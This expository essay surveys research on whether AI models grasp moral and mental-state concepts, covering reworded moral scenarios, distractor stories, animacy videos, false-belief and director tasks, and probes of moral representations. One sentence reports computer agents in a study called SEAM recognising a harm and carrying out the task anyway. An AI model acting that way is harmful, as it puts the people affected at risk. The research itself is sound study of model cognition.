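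Removing the idea of harm from training text would be harder than removing medicine, because ordinary words such as "shoved" convey it. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) considers removing text about consciousness. It warns that a model might still describe the missing concept indirectly, and that heavy filtering would probably make the whole model worse. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) suggests using a model trained mainly on Wikipedia as a stand-in, but that would not remove the concept, since Wikipedia has articles on consciousness, pain and ethics.

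For harm and wrongness, a reasonable design would compare three versions of the same collection:

- the full text,
- the text without moral verdicts, which keeps "Tom shoved his sister and she needed stitches" but loses "Pushing is dangerous, and one must not do it", and
- the text without an equal amount of unrelated material.

The third version would show how much damage filtering does on its own. A commenter on *pretraining an llm without mentions of consciousness*, a proposal for such an experiment, recommends first removing an unrelated concept such as love, to see how readily a missing concept comes back. To test a model's grasp of false beliefs, researchers would remove verbs such as "think" and "believe" but keep descriptions of what people saw and did. They would also need a fairly large model, because a small one might fail even when trained on the full text. The words would have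 to be missing from the start of training, since *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moral structure arises before fine-tuning.

The tests would also have to avoid the missing words. Researchers cannot ask a model that has never encountered "wrong" whether pushing is wrong, but they can have it predict where a mistaken person will look for a marble, or whether bystanders will comfort the girl or her brother. They could also save a copy of the model before adding the missing text, then teach it the word "wrong" from a few labelled examples. If it needed hardly more examples than a model trained on the full text and applied the word correctly to new kinds of act, it had probably already grouped those acts together. That grouping would have come from descriptions of events, though people would have chosen which events to describe.

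## Tests that separate a copied verdict from a usable concept

A person who hears that pushing is dangerous may learn only to repeat the sentence, or may learn a concept they can apply to pushes nobody has described. Blind adults seem to have learned concepts of colour that they can apply to new cases.

To find out whether a language model has copied a verdict or learned a usable concept, researchers change a familiar case so that the familiar answer no longer fits. If the original case is a girl pushing her brother off a wall, they might add that he asked her to and that he lands in a deep pool. Most of the words stay the same, but few people would call this push wrong. Researchers can also add a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the girl having just smelled rotten fish. A model with a usable concept should change its answer after the first kind of change but not after the second. Passing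 both tests would show that the concept works, whether or not it came from human text.

### Moral scenarios with a few words changed

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's ratings at 0.95. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that the wording of these scenarios was common in the model's training text. They reworded 30 of the scenarios so that the text stayed similar but the meaning changed. For example, they changed a scenario in which someone cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him" so that the person does it "to shave him".

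After exclusions, the sample was 374 Americans, who each rated either the original or the reworded acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both sets ten times: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama further trained on about ten million human answers from psychology experiments. Both the people and the models were told that odd wording was not a mistake.

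The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios. On the reworded ones, the correlation fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for Centaur and 0.64 for Llama. The table gives average ratings for four of the pairs.

| Act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
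| Closing the elevator door before an elderly neighbour can get in | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Closing the elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in | 1.22 | −3.28 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.78 | −3.96 |
| Setting traps to kill rats | 1.24 | −1.59 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair cross a busy intersection | 3.32 | 3.76 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection | 1.76 | 3.60 |

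People rated the campaign much worse when the prisoners were guilty, while GPT-4o-mini's rating hardly changed. Across all 30 scenarios, the rewording changed people's average rating by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. It changed the sign of people's average rating in eight scenarios and of GPT-4o-mini's in none.

The near-perfect agreement on the original scenarios was not strong evidence of moral understanding, because every act in them is clearly good or clearly bad. A rater who gave all the good acts one score and all the bad acts another would also have reached 0.99. But the later drop in correlation somewhat overstates the models' failure, because people's ratings of the reworded acts are closer together, with many near zero, which makes a high correlation harder to reach. People misread scenarios too. They gave a positive rating to helping a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection,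 presumably because many took it to mean helping him across.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to similar wording rather than to similar meaning. This fits GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.99. It fits Llama and Centaur less clearly, because their correlations of 0.80 and 0.83 did not differ significantly from the human correlation of 0.54 after correction for multiple tests.

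GPT-4o-mini may also have misread the case. If it missed the word "rightfully", it could have applied a sound concept of justice to the wrong facts. Asking it first whether the prisoners were guilty would help to distinguish a misreading from a faulty concept of justice.

Three of the four models came out in 2024 or earlier, and the fourth, Centaur, is a modified version of one of them. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The ratings are public, so the test is easy to repeat, but a fair repeat would need new rewordings because newer models may have been trained on the published ones.

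### Details that should make no difference

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, made the opposite kind of change. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant but had no bearing on the moral question. One story describes a foul smell, for example. In their main test, they put a story before a moral scenario, with the word "Later" in between. The model then chose between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. Where one action followed a common moral rule and the other broke it, they calculated

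P(follows the rule) / (P(follows the rule) + P(breaks the rule))

from the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers, averaged over both orders of the options.

Unpleasant stories lowered this figure for Llama 3.2 3B by over 30 per cent on average, even in clear-cut scenarios. Pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too. Compared with a neutral story, an unpleasant one lowered the figure by little more than 10 per cent in any model, which suggests that much of Llama's drop came from adding any story at all. Unpleasant pictures generally had a similar but weaker effect in the two models the researchers tested with them.

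GPT-4.1's verdicts were steadier. The stories did not significantly shift them in two further tests, on everyday acts and on disputes posted on Reddit. The other three models have only three or four billion weights each, so size may explain the difference, but one large model is not enough to establish that.

Morally irrelevant details influence people too. Older experiments suggest that people help more when they smell cinnamon rolls and less when they hear a lawnmower, although critics dispute some of this work. Someone who helps less when a lawnmower is running still knows what helping is. Similarly, a model whose answers shift may still have a concept of wrongness, but the shift shows that something other than the morally relevant facts affects its verdict.

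### Living actors and pushed objects

These tests all describe the event in words. To find out whether a concept learned from text also works outside text, researchers can show a silent event to a vision-language model, which has learned from both text and images.

*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) adapts Woodward's test with the swapped toys. In half of its 200 cartoon videos, a person or animal walks up to one of two objects. In the other half, a swinging pendulum knocks something lifeless, such as a ball, towards one of them. The two objects then trade places, and the viewer picks which of two pictures is more likely to come next. A girl who wanted the cake should follow it to its new position, but a ball knocked the same way should roll to the same place as before.

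Treger and Ullman scored the two kinds of video separately, for 200 adults who watched one video each and for eight models. Comparing how often the adults and each model predicted that the actor would follow the object in each kind of video is also useful, because a viewer who always predicted this would be right about every living actor without distinguishing a girl from a ball.

| | Expected a living actor to follow the object | Expected a pushed thing to follow the object | Difference |
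|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 19% | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 51% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 53% | −12 |

With 100 videos of each kind, chance could produce a difference of up to about 14 points. Only four of the eight models, the more recent or stronger one from each company, clearly treated living actors differently from pushed things. Claude Opus 4.6 got only 37 per cent of the living actors right because it usually expected both living actors and pushed things to repeat their paths, though it expected this far more often of pushed things.

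The actors in these videos are easy to name. A model that recognises a girl can use what it learned from text about what girls want, and it may need the motion only to tell which object she went to. The result shows that recent models can apply knowledge from text to a silent cartoon, at least when they can recognise the characters.

Treger and Ullman also tested how much it helps a network to be given the relevant distinction. They trained two copies of a network on similar sequences and gave one copy a label for each actor, "animate" or "non-animate". They didn't explain the labels, so that copy had to learn what they implied. After 320 training examples, it predicted the actors' moves perfectly, while the unlabelled copy reached about 80 per cent. With four times as many examples, the unlabelled copy reached only 87 per cent.

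The label provides very little human testimony, since it sorts the actors without describing them. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the network to infer the label from whether the actor had moved by itself, and it did nearly as well. Self-propelled motion already attracts newly hatched chicks, so a learner might be able to make this distinction without being told it.

### Triangles that coax and mock

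Since 2000, psychologists have used a set of short silent animations in which two triangles move around. Triangles have no familiar wants, yet adults readily describe one as coaxing or mocking the other. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine vision-language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on twelve of these clips. In four clips, one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives the other; in four, one chases or follows the other; and in four, they drift independently.

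Each model described what happened, and three other language models scored each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles. The nine models averaged 2.3 on the clips of persuading, mocking and deceiving, and all of them scored below the 4.3 that typical adults had averaged in an earlier study. The models' descriptions of chasing and following were much closer to adults'.

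The way the models received the clips makes it uncertain whether they can attribute simple goals to a triangle but not an intention to influence what another triangle thinks. The researchers turned each 20-second clip into a grid of 16 stills, more than a second apart, which could miss much of the teasing. When they ran the clips backwards for four of the models, the average score hardly changed, which suggests that these models made little use of the order of events. Numbering the stills helped. Five of the nine models then attributed the most intention to the mocking and deceiving clips, less to the chases and least to the drifting, while none did so without numbers.

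The scoring also differed, because people rated the adults' descriptions and language models rated the ones written by models. Still, a gap of two points on a five-point scale is large. To find the cause, researchers could give the models a written account of the same movements with no words for intentions, such as "the small triangle approaches, stops and backs away". If the models then recognised the coaxing, their concept of coaxing would be sound, and their difficulty would be in following the motion.

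### Questions about intentions in video

Video of people offers more clues than triangles do, and often more words. *SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses clips from *Detroit: Become Human*, a video game whose story depends on the player's decisions. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 84 per cent of 74 questions about characters' intentions, compared with 93 per cent for people. But each question comes with a written background and six possible answers, and Gemini also heard the dialogue. GPT-4o, which received 32 stills and no sound, scored 85 per cent. So it is unclear how much the models needed the pictures. To find out, the researchers would have to test the models without them.

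The models did worse on questions about what would have happened if a character had acted differently. The correct answers come from the game's branching story, which includes the other outcome. Gemini 3 Pro scored 62 per cent on these questions, GPT-4o 50 per cent and people 88 per cent. The result matters for harm because harm depends on how someone would otherwise have fared.

One of GPT-4o's errors looks very much like copied knowledge. In the story, a negotiator can send a police helicopter away or keep it near an agitated character. When asked what keeping it there would lead to, the model chose an answer about the wind from the rotor blades. That answer might be sensible in a real siege, but here the helicopter matters because it makes the character more agitated.

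The gap between models and people is wider in real footage. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, asked 8,000 questions about everyday videos, some on people's goals and others on how things move. The best of 27 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 57 per cent, while 11 trained annotators averaged 91 per cent. The strongest models tested date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

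Gu and colleagues also checked whether the models could see the relevant details in the frames. For 200 of the questions, they wrote a simpler one about the same frames, such as whether a certain object was present. Six of seven models answered 70 to 86 per cent correctly, at least 32 percentage points better than on the original questions. The models could often recognise what was in the frames without working out what followed from it.

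Questions about goals may not be especially hard, however. In a small comparison of questions about the same videos, questions about goals or predictions were not reliably harder than simpler ones. Training a small model on questions about intentions raised its score on such questions by 7.3 points, and the same amount of training on physical questions raised the same score by 4.3 points.

Concepts learned from text carry over to silent scenes, but unevenly. The newest models use them well when the scene is simple and they can name the actor, but do much worse when they have to infer the intention from the movement itself.

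### Beliefs in stories

Psychologists have published the standard false-belief stories many times, so a language model's training text may include the answers. In 2023, Sean Trott and colleagues tested GPT-3, an early large model, on written stories of this kind to see how much a learner could get from the statistics of language alone. GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people, and its predictions did not fully account for people's answers. The researchers concluded that exposure to language could explain part of how people learn to reason about beliefs, but not all of it. Their 2026 comparison with 41 models, described earlier, suggests the same.

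Later models scored higher, which started a dispute over what the scores meant. Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 had solved three quarters of 40 newly written tasks. To solve a task, it had to answer eight versions of its story correctly, including some in which the character knew the truth.

Critics responded by making small changes to the stories used in these tests. In one well-known story, a bag of popcorn has "chocolate" written on it, and someone who hasn't looked inside reads the label. In the altered version, the bag is transparent, so that person can see the popcorn and isn't mistaken. Schröder and colleagues recount that researchers found models failed to account for such changes and gave absurd answers.

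A model can't answer new stories with memorised answers, but it may still apply a memorised pattern in which the character who was absent or misinformed is always wrong. The failure with the transparent bag fits that explanation, but it also fits a model that handles mistaken beliefs correctly and doesn't connect "transparent" with being able to see inside. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the model what the person can see, and then what the person believes.

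### Knowing what someone can see and using it

Zhang and colleagues used pictures to ask their nine models a similar pair of questions. Coloured blocks of different sizes stand on a table, with a figure called the director on the far side. A partition hides the largest block from the director but not from the model. The director asks for the largest block to be moved. Since the director can't see that block, the request must refer to the next largest.

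The models correctly identified which blocks the director could see 71 per cent of the time, but they chose the right block to move 12 per cent of the time. In 78 per cent of cases they chose the hidden block. Seven of the nine models never chose correctly, while Gemini 3.0 Pro always did. All seven models that took a control test without the partition chose the right block at least 11 times out of 12, so the instruction itself was not the problem.

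Many of the models therefore had the necessary information but didn't use it. When the researchers made them say what the director could see and then choose, their accuracy rose to 59 per cent. Three models went from no correct choices to at least ten out of twelve, but GPT-5.4 still got none right. The computer agents in *SEAM* failed in a similar way when they recognised a harm but carried out the task anyway.

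Adults make this mistake too. In earlier studies, they did about 44 percentage points worse at acting on the director's view than at reporting it, compared with 59 points for the models. A learner can thus have a concept but fail to apply it unless prompted, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence that the concept is missing.

### Moral categories inside language models

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone whether it missed a fact or lacked a concept, so they also examine its internal activity. Several start from Moral Foundations Theory, which divides moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

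*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looks for a direction in a model's activity that corresponds to each of five moral concerns. For care, the researchers average the activity produced by scenarios about care and subtract the average for a comparison set, such as breaches of social convention. They then measure how far Reddit posts, which people have labelled by moral concern, lie along that direction. In all seven models that had only been pretrained, every direction ranked posts about its own concern above other posts more than 55 per cent of the time. That threshold is not demanding, since chance would give 50 per cent.

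Fine-tuning changed the strength of these distinctions without creating them. It strengthened the distinction for care in Llama 3.1 8B and weakened all five in Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers also added each direction to a model's activity while the model answered a questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of 70 cases, increasing the amount added shifted the answers steadily as expected. The directions can therefore influence a model's stated moral concerns, but this doesn't test whether the model applies those concerns correctly to a new case.

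*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traces how such distinctions develop during pretraining. It adds liberty to the list and trains six linear probes on OLMo models, one for each concern. Each probe distinguishes moral sentences from neutral ones with similar wording, and its weights define a direction in the space of the model's activations. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

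In an untrained model, the probes were right about half the time and the average cosine was 0.06. After 5,000 steps of pretraining, they were right 97 per cent of the time and the cosine was 0.34. The cosine then fell to 0.29 over the next 31,000 steps. In the finished model it was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral distinctions such as tense and topic. The moral categories are therefore distinct but have something in common. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the common element might be emotional charge rather than morality, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal are usually upsetting.

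Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care will be grouped with fairness and liberty, but in 10 of the 16 layers it was grouped with sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to the statistics of the training text, where both care and sanctity may involve protecting something vulnerable. That explanation is plausible, since the model learned only from text, but it is inferred from the grouping itself. One could test it by counting how often the two concerns appear in similar contexts, or by changing those frequencies and retraining the model. The test of the theory's own grouping was also too weak to be conclusive, because six categories can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, which makes 0.10 the lowest possible p-value.

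The results of these studies depend heavily on the labels. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered a model's activity without using them, the clusters barely matched the six categories, scoring 0.032 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. As with photographs and pleasantness, researchers can use people's labels to find a distinction that isn't prominent in the model.

### What supposed moral circuits respond to

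A part of a model that affects moral answers might respond specifically to morality, to any judgement of good and bad, or just to the word "morally". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) separates these possibilities with 227 pairs of short phrases. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. In the non-moral pairs, someone might inspect or forget a tent before a camping trip, or greet or avoid the host of a party. Five people who didn't know the study's purpose confirmed that the non-moral pairs had little to do with morality.

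The researchers had 14 models complete sentences such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally". They measured a model's judgement as the total probability of words like "right" and "good" minus that of words like "wrong" and "bad". They also ran a sentence about mocking, then reran it with the output of one attention head replaced by that head's output from the comforting sentence. The change in the judgement shows how much the head contributes to it. The researchers used a separate set of moral pairs to pick out ten heads in each model.

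These ten heads had the same function for manners and prudence as for morality. When the sentence contained "morally", their share of the total effect was the same on moral pairs as on the other norms (a ratio of 1.00). Without that word, the ratio was 0.90. For each kind of norm, switching the heads off removed between a fifth and a quarter of the preference for the better act. On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, it removed 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, while switching off ten random heads removed 1 to 3 per cent.

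The heads responded somewhat less to pairs about things, such as a good or bad harvest. But when something good or bad happened to a person and nobody was to blame, they contributed as much as they did for norms, as long as the word "morally" was absent. The heads seem to represent something closer to how well things go for people than to wrongness.

Liga and colleagues also searched for moral features, using a method that breaks a model's activity down into thousands of components, only a few of which are active at a time. In one small Llama model, 91 components seemed to respond to moral content, with an average activity of 0.150 on moral sentences and 0.001 on neutral ones. But they were mostly detecting the word "morally". Their average activity on the neutral sentences rose to 0.096 when the researchers ended those sentences with "morally", and their average on the moral sentences fell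 to 0.007 when those ended with "typically".

The models can nevertheless tell moral matters from other kinds. After a few examples, 81 to 92 per cent of their completions of "is a matter of" matched the standard that the human raters had chosen. Nucci's four-year-old made a similar distinction between hitting and being noisy. In seven of eight models, removing or replacing the information about which standard applied weakened the moral preference by 2 to 11 per cent, so that information plays a small part in the verdict.

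The same methods could show where a model goes wrong on the reworded scenarios. Researchers could train a linear probe on other sentences to detect whether someone is guilty, then apply it to the model's internal activity while the model rates the two campaigns to free prisoners. If the probe didn't distinguish the guilty prisoners from the innocent ones, the model would have failed to represent the difference. If the probe did distinguish them but the model gave both campaigns the same rating, the model would have represented the prisoners' guilt without using it in the verdict.
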